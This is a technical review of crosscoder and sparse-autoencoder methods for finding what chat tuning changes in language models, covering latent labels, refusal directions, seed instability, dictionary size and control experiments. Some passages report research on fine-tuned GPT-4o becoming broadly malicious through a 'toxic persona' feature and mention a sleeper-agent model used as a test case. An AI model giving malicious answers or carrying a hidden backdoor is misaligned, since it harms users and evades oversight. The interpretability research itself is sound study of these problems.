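The latents that look specific to the chat model are a tiny part of the dictionary. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, about 85 percent of the latents are labeled shared, which means only that their two decoder vectors have similar lengths. Minder and colleagues left these shared latents largely unexplored but expect them to capture important differences between the models.

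Suppose both models have a feature for refusal. On token $x$, it adds $a_m(x)\,d_m$ to the activation of model $m$, where $d_m$ is a direction of length 1 and $a_m(x)$ is the feature's strength. Chat tuning could make the feature stronger or weaker on the same tokens, make it active on different tokens, or turn its direction. It could also leave all of this alone and change how the later layers respond. A standard crosscoder handles these changes very differently:

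| What changes | Example | Usual result in a crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Refusal is twice as strong on the same tokens | One latent with decoder vectors of unequal length |
| Context | Refusal becomes active after harmful requests | Separate latents for one model, or more reconstruction error |
| Direction | Refusal points 30 degrees away from its old direction | One latent with a lower cosine between its two vectors |
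| Downstream effect | Later layers now turn the same activation into "I cannot" | No visible change |

### Strength and direction

Larger changes in strength occur among the unlabeled BatchTopK latents. Those with scores between 0.6 and 0.9 have a chat vector 1.25 to 5 times as long as the base vector, so both models have the concept but the chat model represents it more strongly.

Minder and colleagues interpret the general shift of scores towards the chat model as a sign that the chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model. But a general increase in activation size shifts every score, so one would have to compare each latent's length ratio with the typical ratio to find the concepts that chat tuning strengthened. With a typical ratio of 1.1, a latent whose vectors are equally long in both models would have become slightly weaker relative to the rest.

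Decoder norms don't measure direction, so Minder and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each shared latent's two decoder vectors. It was above 0.9 for 90 percent of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder but only 61 percent in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where about 24,000 had a cosine of 0.9 or less. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, and their difference is 45 percent as long as either one.

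Some of these 24,000 latents may each combine two different concepts rather than represent one feature that chat tuning rotated. The BatchTopK crosscoder counts a latent as one active latent however far apart its two vectors point. If one concept in the base model and another in the chat model tend to occur on the same tokens, the crosscoder can represent both with one active latent instead of two. The L1 penalty is the same for one two-sided latent as for two one-sided ones, so it doesn't favor combining them. An L1 crosscoder may therefore split many of the poorly aligned latents, which would leave mostly well-aligned ones in its shared group.

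The vectors' initialization doesn't explain the gap. Both crosscoders started with identical vectors for the two models, so some of the agreement could be left over from initialization. But the BatchTopK vectors started 20 times as long as the L1 vectors, so they should have turned more slowly and kept more of that initial agreement. To tell rotated features from merged ones, researchers would have to steer each model with its own vector and compare the effects.

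### Pairs with nearly the same direction

The L1 crosscoder's 109 pairs of nearly parallel latents, mentioned earlier as a sign of latent decoupling, are also evidence about context. In each pair, the chat vector of a chat-only latent has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base vector of a base-only latent. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so these matches can't be chance.

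Minder and colleagues measured how often the two latents in a pair are active on different tokens. They call an activation high if it exceeds 70 percent of the maximum that either latent reaches. Among tokens where at least one latent is high, their divergence score is the share where the other is below 30 percent of that maximum. The score ranges from 0, when high activations coincide, to 1, when they never do.

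About 60 percent of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. Other pairs overlapped substantially, most likely because the L1 loss split one shared latent in two, which would make the chat-only label an artifact. For the pairs that rarely overlap, Minder and colleagues suggest that the base and chat models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. The chat-only latent would then reflect a real effect of chat tuning, but not a new concept.

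A pair can also score high because its latents differ in strength, even if they are active in the same contexts. Suppose a base-only latent is active on exactly the same tokens as its chat-only partner but always a quarter as strongly. Whenever the chat-only latent is high, the base-only latent is below the 30 percent line, and the base-only latent never counts as high itself. The pair therefore gets a score of 1. Correlating the two activations would avoid this problem.

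The 109 pairs also cannot explain most of the 2,132 latents falsely labeled chat-only. In most cases, the base model's version of the concept must be spread over several latents, point in a somewhat different direction, or be missing from the reconstruction.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only latents has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent that scores below 0.6. If chat tuning had extended an old refusal feature to new tokens, the crosscoder could have used a shared latent for the old tokens and a chat-only latent with the same direction for the new ones. The absence of such pairs suggests that the chat-only latents are not simple extensions of single shared latents. They could still be mixtures of several old directions, or old directions that chat tuning turned by more than 26 degrees.

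### Why new and reused features look alike

Each latent has the same activation in both models, so an old shared latent can't represent refusal that becomes active after harmful requests only in the chat model. The crosscoder can instead add a latent whose base-model vector has length zero, as it would if refusal were an entirely new concept.

Latent scaling doesn't separate the two cases either, because it leaves out tokens on which the latent is inactive. A researcher has to check whether the base model uses the same direction in other text. Even if it does, the direction may not mean the same thing in both places, so the researcher also has to read the texts.

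### Tied crosscoders

The tied crosscoder is designed to make this connection during training. It organises its latents into groups of three, each with a single base decoder vector and a single chat decoder vector. Within a group, one activation is shared by the two models, one belongs to the base model and one to the chat model. The reconstructions are

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}})\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}})\, d_i^{\text{chat}},$$

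with the decoders' offsets left out. In the earlier example, refusal was active in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on 40 and in the base model alone on 20. A single tied group can represent all of this. Its shared activation covers the 100 tokens, and its other two activations cover the 40 and the 20.

With an ordinary penalty, the loss would be the same for using the shared activation as for using the other two together. The designers therefore added a weight, $\eta$, that reduces the penalty on the shared activation when it is greater than 1. They trained 16,384 groups on the 14th layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with $\eta$ = 2 and 250 million tokens from the Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

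To find what chat tuning changed, they counted how often each group's chat activation and shared activation were active, then divided the chat count by the shared count. In the refusal example, this ratio would be 40/100 = 0.4. The groups with the highest ratios mostly concerned behaviour people want from a chat model, such as detecting instructions, refusing, offering help and writing step-by-step lists.

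One group with a ratio of about 0.2 responds to refusals. Its chat activation is strongest when an assistant refuses a user. Its base activation, measured on the Pile, is strongest on refusals in question-and-answer text and in replies to requests. Another group's chat activation responds to similar assistant refusals, but its base activation responds to legal and medical disclaimers. The researchers conclude that the chat model's refusals combine several kinds of refusal found in the base model.

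A group for the end of a conversation shows that a change of context can be fairly trivial. It activates mostly on the line break before "User:" in the base model and mostly on an end-of-document marker in the chat model. Both models seem to represent the end of an exchange but have learned different signs for it.

The designers found no group in which the chat activation was active more often than the shared one. The chat model may have no entirely new concepts, but the penalty also favoured shared activations. The designers tried only one value of $\eta$ and think a smaller one might reveal new latents. The conversations also seem to have used plain speaker labels, so the crosscoder was unlikely to learn latents that depend on Gemma's template.

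The two decoder vectors in a group can also point in different directions. Their shared activation shows that both are useful on the same tokens, which is good but incomplete evidence that they represent the same concept. Still, the refusal examples are more informative than a list of chat-only latents, because each comes with base-model text that can be searched for its origin. The designers tried to get the same information from a standard crosscoder by finding the five base vectors closest to an interpretable chat-exclusive latent, but they could not interpret the results.

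### When two old features become linked

Training may make features active in new places by changing which ones occur together. The tied crosscoder's designers tested this with two colours that Gemma 2 2B already represents. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 texts that continue with "blue" and 1,000 that continue with "green". A second copy got the same texts with the two colours swapped in half of each set, so it had to treat both colours as likely continuations, while the first copy kept them apart.

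They then trained a standard crosscoder on the two copies. For each copy, it learned an exclusive latent whose three most promoted tokens included "blue" and "green". The cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder vectors was 0.97. Changing how the two colours occurred together was enough to produce latents that appeared exclusive, even though neither colour was new to either model.

In a comparison with the original Gemma 2 2B, the result looked even more like a new feature. The swapped copy got an exclusive blue-and-green latent, while the original got none. The only sign of an older origin was a shared latent for the two colours, whose cosine with the exclusive latent was 0.91. The cutoffs for "exclusive" were loose, at 0.3 and 0.7, so these latents may have kept a substantial vector in the other model. The training task is also artificial, since half of its answers contradict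 the text. Still, the experiment gives a clear reason not to assume that an exclusive latent is a new concept.

Harm and refusal could be a real pair of this kind. On the internet, people answer harmful questions and decline harmless ones, so pretraining does little to link harm and refusal closely. Chat tuning rewards the model for refusing harmful requests.

To look for this link, the designers used existing SAEs with 16,384 latents for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. They collected 84 prompts likely to lead to "I cannot", 84 likely to lead to "Yes", 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. In each model, they picked the latents more active on the "I cannot" prompts than on the "Yes" prompts, and counted how many were also more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They report a larger overlap in the chat model, but in their summary of the experiment they say the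 overlap is larger in the base model.

This is weak evidence. The two models had separately trained SAEs, so the overlap could differ because the dictionaries divide up the same concepts differently. Running one dictionary on both models would remove this problem. A second weakness is that the designers chose the "I cannot" and "Yes" prompts according to what the smaller Gemma 2 2B would probably write.

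In a standard crosscoder, chat-exclusive latents had closer neighbours among the base model's vectors than shared latents did, when each shared latent's own base vector was left out. By this measure, the chat-exclusive latents were less exclusive than the shared ones. The designers used the same loose cutoffs here, and the absence of twins in the BatchTopK crosscoder suggests that the pattern depends partly on the training loss.

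### Base latents that become active on new prompts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) test one fixed dictionary on both the base and chat models. They use "feature drift" to mean a change in when, and how strongly, existing features activate. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Moving from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and replacing the base model with the chat model added only 2 to 3 percent, so the kind of text mattered more than the tuning. The unexplained variance rose very little for the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

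They then asked whether the SAEs transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. On ordinary web text, the cosine between base and chat activations was below 0.9 for 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on depth. For these tokens, they calculated

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\|h^{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(h^{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

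averaging the squared errors over tokens. A value below 1 means that the base SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Since the SAE keeps 100 latents per token, the two models had between about 18 and 67 active latents in common.

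Galichin and colleagues take these results to confirm that fine-tuning recombines old concepts. The results do show that a base dictionary captures much of the change on these tokens, but an explained ratio below 1 is easy to achieve. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, their squared difference is 20 percent of the squared length of either. An SAE that leaves 10 percent of that squared length unexplained would score 0.5, whatever the unexplained part contains. A new feature could be in that part, or could be approximated by several old latents. The low overlap also comes partly from selecting tokens on which the activations differ. A random change of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

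In their refusal experiment, they computed a refusal direction at layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same difference between averages as the earlier refusal studies. For each model, they then found the base-SAE latents whose activations increased most from harmless to harmful instructions, and looked for the combination of these latents' decoder vectors that best matched the refusal direction.

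| Latents used | Cosine, chosen from the base model's activations | Cosine, chosen from the chat model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The two lists of 64 latents had only five in common. All the latents came from the base model's dictionary, but harmful requests activated mostly different ones after chat tuning.

Removing the combination built from 64 chat-chosen latents lowered the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 percent, as much as removing the full refusal direction did. Adding the combination to harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them. Removing the combination built from base-chosen latents left about 70 percent of responses to harmful requests safe, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5 percent of harmless requests.

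This is good causal evidence that directions from a base dictionary can control refusal in the chat model, but weaker evidence that refusal consists entirely of old features. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26 percent of the direction's squared length, so the other 74 percent could include something the base dictionary lacks.

The comparison also favours the chat-chosen latents, because the target direction comes from the chat model's activations. The chat-chosen combinations controlled refusal well only with 32 latents or more, where their cosine with the target direction was at least 0.44. The base-chosen combination never exceeded 0.34, so it may have failed only because it was a poorer match. The two models' inputs were also formatted differently, with activations taken from the last template token in the chat model and from a line break in the base model, so some latents may have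 changed because of the format rather than chat tuning.

Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent from base models, but the base models that Kissane and colleagues tested often refused. So in some models, chat tuning could have strengthened an existing link between harm and refusal instead of creating a new one.

### Personas and backtracking

Two studies of other kinds of fine-tuning give clearer examples of reuse, although neither compares a base model with its ordinary chat version. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned the post-trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in a narrow area, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out why, the researchers used their SAE, trained on pretraining text, to compare each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.

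From its 2.1 million latents, they selected 1,000 whose activations had risen strongly. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They call the most effective one the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Among the advice and code models they examined, how much the latent's activation rose also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

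The latent's activation rose measurably when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the data was bad for health advice and 75 percent for code. The label "shared" would be correct for this latent in a crosscoder, but anyone who searched only for new latents would miss the main effect of the training. The researchers caution that their fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the model's representations to stay similar. They think more extensive training may require crosscoders.

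Later studies add controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, which cancels out latents that rise merely because the model was trained on a lot of medical text, for example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies its persona directions before training any misaligned model and tests them against random ones. Identifying the directions in advance supports reuse more strongly than finding and naming them afterwards.

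*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, when a reasoning model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. Both models read the same reasoning, which the reasoning model had written for 300 problems. At layer 10, the researchers averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, then subtracted the overall average.

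The directions from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it write words such as "wait" much more often, but adding either to the base model had no such effect. The base direction also didn't simply raise the probability of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that only the reasoning model has learned to use.

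This is a change in downstream effect, which a crosscoder at layer 10 would miss because it is trained only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. Refusal seems to work differently, since the base models in Kissane and colleagues' tests already responded to a chat model's refusal direction.

Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They tested one reasoning model, and their direction is active on so much text that it does not reliably predict backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, but their direction had a much larger effect. They suspect that the direction is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking.

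*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that reasoning training makes a broader change. It describes a model's chain of thought as a sequence of internal states and finds that transitions between these states are more clearly differentiated in reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) than in their base models. Transferring the reasoning models' dynamics into base models improved performance on difficult problems. These findings are compatible with those of Ward and colleagues, because training could change the order in which a model uses its existing directions without adding new ones.

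## How dictionary size, sparsity, seed, layer and data change the count

Even for the same two models, the number of latents that look new depends on the dictionary's size, how many latents may be active, the layer and text used for training, and the random seed that sets the starting weights. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how dictionary size and sparsity affect results in other settings.

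### Seeds and separately trained dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured this difference by training SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changing only the random seed.

Latent 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 500 in another, so the latents had to be paired up. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. One run used the encoder vectors and another used the decoder vectors. A latent counts as matched if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

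For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents had a match in an SAE trained with a different seed. The share was 42 percent for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. With nine Pythia SAEs, each trained with a different seed, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

The strict matching rule explains part of this. In an earlier post on the work, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's group, also tried a looser rule that ignores the cosine and requires only that both runs choose the same partner. More than 30 percent of the latents in the largest Pythia SAEs still failed the looser rule.

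Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, and counts every unmatched chat latent as new. With a match rate of 30 percent, about 92,000 of 131,000 latents would look new even if chat tuning had changed nothing. The researcher could hardly detect a real addition of a few hundred latents, because a change of one percentage point in the match rate moves the count by about 1,300.

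Separate SAEs can also match for reasons unrelated to the models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed. Dictionaries from that suite may therefore match each other better than dictionaries started from different seeds would.

Interpreting the unmatched latents doesn't show which of them would reappear with another seed. One Pythia latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation identified the right texts 86.5 percent of the time. Its partner in the other SAE responds to letters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two is only 0.10. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a more extreme case, in which SAEs trained on a random model had few latents that recurred across seeds, yet automatic explanations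 of the SAEs' latents could still score well.

That paper's results for trained models are more encouraging. Across several models, layers and dictionary sizes, it found a large set of stable latents and a smaller unstable set. SAEs that learn an activation threshold were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, so architecture may explain some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results.

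### What joint training fixes

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because each latent has one decoder vector per model. But the seed still affects which concepts the dictionary includes. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their partitioned crosscoder for Llama and Qwen with three seeds. The broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but the latent for American exceptionalism and the narrower latents for pro-China narratives appeared in only two.

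Their design also shows that a researcher can set the count directly. They reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for exclusive latents, which fixed the number of such latents before training. With 1 or 3 percent reserved, the crosscoder missed some of the narrower latents. Most of the reserved latents did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

For Gemma 2 2B, the counts of 3,176 and 134 chat-only latents each come from a single crosscoder. There is some reason to expect many of the 134 to recur in another crosscoder. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the most frequently active latents tended to have a match in all the other SAEs, and Gemma's chat-only latents are often more active than its shared ones. But a significant number of the unmatched latents in that experiment were also very active.

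The L1 penalty makes SAEs more stable across seeds, even at the same sparsity. If crosscoders behave the same way, switching from L1 to BatchTopK makes the chat-only label more accurate but the latents less consistent across seeds. Greater stability would not make the L1 counts accurate, because the loss causes shrinkage and decoupling, which would affect every run.

Testing a single dictionary on more text can't replace training it again. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on a tiny story-writing model and compared them on stories about animals and family. The 95 percent interval for its main measure ran from 0.023 to 0.030 when it reflected only the choice of documents, and from 0.016 to 0.037, almost three times as wide, when it included variation between seeds.

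*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows linguistic features through a model's pretraining, uses three seeds for every crosscoder and averages the quality scores across them. This is better than relying on one run, but the average doesn't show whether the same latents appear with every seed.

### Larger dictionaries

In the two L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, a larger dictionary seems to yield more new latents. The smaller crosscoder was released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and the larger one is from Minder and colleagues.

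| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Chat-only latents | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Training text | 400 million tokens, Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 200 million tokens, FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M, used twice |
| Conversation format | Plain speaker labels | Gemma's chat template |
| L0 | 81 | About 100 |
| Explained variance | About 77% | About 84% |
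| Activation lengths | Rescaled to the same average | Longer in the chat model |

The larger dictionary has 4.5 times as many latents and 12 times as many chat-only labels, but the runs differ in every row of the table, so we can't attribute the increase to size. Most of the additional labels may be false. At most 982 of the 3,176 latents labeled chat-only can pass the chat-specific test, and those 982 make up 1.3 percent of the larger dictionary.

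There are still good reasons to expect dictionary size to affect the count. In a small dictionary, concepts shared by both models tend to displace those exclusive to one, so a larger dictionary should have room for more of the chat model's rare features. A larger dictionary can also split one concept into several latents. Suppose chat tuning adds a refusal feature with three varieties, for weapons, medicine and law, each with a slightly different direction that the base model lacks. A small dictionary might use one chat-only latent for their common direction and leave the differences in the reconstruction error. A larger one could give each variety its own latent, which would raise the count from one to three without any change in the chat model.

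A larger dictionary can also lower the count of chat-only latents. This time, suppose both models represent the three subjects, and only the refusal direction is new. All directions are perpendicular and have length 1. On each refusal, the base model's activation is the subject direction, and the chat model's is the subject direction plus the refusal direction. A dictionary with four latents can use three shared latents for the subjects and one chat-only latent for refusal. A dictionary with six can keep the three subject latents for ordinary text and add three that each combine a subject with refusal. None of the six is chat-only, because each combined latent also represents its subject in the base model.

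| | Four latents | Six latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a refusal | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on a refusal | 3$\lambda$ | 2.41$\lambda$ |
| Relative decoder norm of the latent that carries refusal | 1 | 0.65 |
| Latent scaling ratio of that latent | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chat-only latents | 1 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger one is sparser, so training an L1 or BatchTopK crosscoder with enough latents would favor it. Each combined latent has a base vector of length 1 and a chat vector of length √2, which gives a score well below the chat-only band. The combined latents have absorbed the general refusal latent, so a count of chat-only latents misses the one thing that chat tuning added.

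Nobody knows the right level of detail for such a dictionary, if there is one. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work showing that an SAE trained on another SAE's latents can break them down into more specific features. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses. In their experiments, larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds. The five refusal latents in the Gemma catalogue could therefore be five concepts, or one way of dividing a smaller number.

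### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, because more active latents give a better reconstruction but are harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 also has a correct value. If it is lower than the number of features actually active on a typical token, the latents mix features.

They showed this with synthetic activations made from five known features, each active 40 percent of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature. When they reversed the correlation, the added component was negative.

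Mixing lowers the error because an SAE with too few active latents can't represent every active feature. If features A and B often occur together, the latent for A can include a little of B to make up for part of what is missing. In a larger test with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favors the wrong dictionary. When L0 was too high, at 18, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many of them correctly.

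In a crosscoder, this could hide a new feature. Suppose refusal exists only in the chat model, harm exists in both models, and the two features usually occur together with a strength of 1 each. If the refusal latent includes 0.3 of the harm direction, its base vector has a length of 0.3 instead of 0. Its relative decoder norm then falls from 1 to 0.86, so it loses the chat-only label. Its latent scaling ratio rises from 0 to 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, just above the strictest cutoff.

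To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $M$ decoder vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between latents' directions should be lowest at the correct L0, as it was in the synthetic test. For Gemma 2 2B, the L0 with the lowest average also gave the best results when the researchers used a few latents to classify text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

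Choosing a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations can therefore make the mixing of correlated features worse. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* accepts a crosscoder if it explains more than 75 percent of the variance in both models and its L0 is at most 250. A dictionary that mixes correlated features could pass this test more easily than a correct one.

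The way L0 changes during training also affects which features an SAE learns. In the synthetic tests, an SAE that started with too many active latents and gradually reduced them recovered the right features, while one that started with too few did not fully recover them. Minder and colleagues reduced the limit on active latents from 1,000 to 200 while training their BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B to avoid dead latents, which may also have reduced mixing.

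### Other layers

Nearly all crosscoder counts for base and chat models come from one layer near the middle of the network. Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 of Gemma's 26 because they expected the richest representations there, and they make no claims about other layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* includes a run on layers 12 to 14 of Llama 3.2 3B, but these layers are also near the middle and don't show how the count changes with depth.

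The count could well be higher in later layers. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers. In the transfer tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Dream-7B, base SAEs also performed noticeably worse only near the output. But those layers prepare the next token, so some of the extra latents might represent changes in wording.

Adding up the counts from all layers can include the same new feature more than once, because a feature written to the residual stream at layer 10 can remain there for many layers. If chat tuning created 100 features and each lasted for ten layers, the layer counts would add up to 1,000. Counts may also be less repeatable in the early layers and the last one, where Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds than in the middle layers.

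### Training text

A feature has to be active often enough in the training data for a dictionary to learn a latent for it. Suppose a feature is active on one in 100,000 tokens of conversation. If a crosscoder were trained on 100 million tokens of conversation, the feature would be active about 1,000 times in its training data. It would be active only about twice in 200 million tokens of web pages if one token in 1,000 came from a similar conversation.

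Given this, it is surprising that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues lost only about 20 percent of their exclusive latents when they removed chat transcripts from the training text. Ordinary pretraining text may contain enough dialogue for the crosscoder to learn most of these latents. Or many of the exclusive latents may have been artifacts of the L1 loss that had little to do with conversation. They didn't report which latents disappeared, so we can't tell how many of the missing 20 percent were real.

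The mix of text also affects which latents count as chat-specific. In the earlier example of latent scaling, a latent was active on 100 tokens and the base model had the concept on 30 of them, for a ratio of 0.3. Suppose those 30 tokens came from web pages and the other 70 from conversations. With twice as much web text, the base model would have the concept on 60 of 130 tokens, for a ratio of 0.46. The latent would no longer fall below a cutoff of 0.4, even though the dictionary and the models were the same.

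This makes counts for different pairs of models harder to compare. Minder and colleagues trained the Meditron3 crosscoders on 50 million tokens of conversation and 39 million of medical text, and the Nemotron crosscoders on equal amounts of conversation and mathematical reasoning. These are sensible choices for finding what each model learned, but some of the difference between the Meditron3 and Nemotron counts and those for Gemma could come from the training text.

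### Tests where nothing has changed

Comparing a model with itself would be the most direct way to measure false alarms, but this test can be too easy. Minder and colleagues, for instance, start each crosscoder with the same weights for both models. If the activations are also identical, every training step changes both sets of weights in the same way, so all scores stay at 0.5 apart from rounding errors, and even an L1 crosscoder would pass. Starting the two decoders from different random weights would make the test harder, because latent decoupling could then appear.

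Meditron3 and Nemotron are a rougher but more realistic check, because their further training was narrow. The BatchTopK crosscoders for these pairs labelled no latents as specific to the fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that the 134 labels for Gemma are not something a BatchTopK crosscoder produces whenever two models differ slightly.

Even with a loose cutoff of 0.6 on the scaling ratio, the BatchTopK counts for Meditron3 and Nemotron were each less than a tenth of the count for Gemma's chat tuning. Some of the latents counted for Meditron3 and Nemotron may be real effects of training, but if they were all noise, the count for chat tuning would still be far above that noise level.

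### Controls for a credible count

A better control would use the same base model in both comparisons. Researchers could train a copy of the Gemma base model further on ordinary web text until its activations had changed about as much as chat tuning changes them. They would then compare the copy with the original, using the same kind of crosscoder, text and cutoffs as for the chat model. If the web-text copy had 100 latents with a ratio below 0.2 and the chat model had 300, only the additional 200 would be evidence of an effect of chat tuning.

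Both comparisons would need several seeds. Researchers could identify recurring latents by matching the chat-only latents of different runs by their chat decoder vectors and the tokens on which they are active. They should check poor matches by hand, because one run may split a latent that another keeps whole.

They would also need to vary dictionary size and L0 separately, using $c_{\text{dec}}$ as a guide to L0, and calculate the scaling ratios on the same held-out text each time. Reporting the ratios separately for web pages, conversations and template tokens would show how much the count depends on the data mixture. If larger dictionaries kept producing more latents for the same few concepts, it would be better to report the number of distinct concepts. A control pair can reveal only false alarms, so the researchers should also include a model with a known change, as Mishra-Sharma and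 colleagues did with the sleeper agent, to see how much the crosscoder misses.

This is feasible for a small model. Minder and colleagues estimate that each Gemma crosscoder takes about ten hours to train on one A100 GPU, and that calculating its ratios takes six hours on the faster H100. Five seeds at three dictionary sizes, for both the chat model and the control, would require 30 crosscoders. At those rates, training them would take about 300 hours on an A100 and calculating their ratios would take 180 hours on an H100, although the largest dictionaries would need more time.

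## Other dictionary methods for comparing models

To find the few differences between two models, a crosscoder has to describe everything the models represent. Other methods start from a dictionary for one model, or describe only the difference between the two, and each can miss changes that another would find.

### SAEs trained on one model

The simplest alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the chat model. Dumas and colleagues trained one with BatchTopK on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, then used latent scaling to find the chat-specific latents. The method uses the base model's activations only in this second step, which gives a ratio for each chat latent.

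This list contained many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had found, and they were highly interpretable. They were active about as often as the shared latents, whereas in the crosscoder the chat-specific latents were active more often. This fits the earlier explanation that exclusive latents have to compete with shared ones for places in the crosscoder.

A chat SAE can't show what chat tuning removed, since it has no latents for features that only the base model has. It also tends to hide the change when an old feature becomes active in new contexts. In the earlier refusal example, the chat model uses the direction on 140 tokens and the base model uses it on 100 of them. A single chat latent would cover all 140, with a ratio of 100/140, or 0.71, so it would look shared. A crosscoder can learn a separate latent for the other 40 tokens.

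One can also run a base model's SAE on both models and look for latents that become more active after tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found its "toxic persona" latent this way, but it compared two post-trained versions of GPT-4o. When Dumas and colleagues tried this method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they couldn't interpret the latents they found.

They offer five possible explanations. Template tokens may disturb the latents' activations, or the two Gemma models may be too different. Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained. Its training text also included conversations, whereas OpenAI's SAE was trained only on pretraining text. Finally, they did not filter out latents that fail to change the model's behaviour when used for steering, a step that may be essential.

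A study by Galichin and colleagues gives this last explanation some support. They did build a working refusal direction for the same chat model from 64 base latents, and they knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, so they could choose latents by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Many latents became more active, and without a behaviour in mind it's much harder to tell which of them matter.

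Latent scaling may also be a poor way to choose among base latents. A base latent with a low ratio might mark a real change of context, or the encoder might be reacting to an unfamiliar chat activation that no latent in the base dictionary represents well. In the second case, the latent's usual meaning would be misleading.

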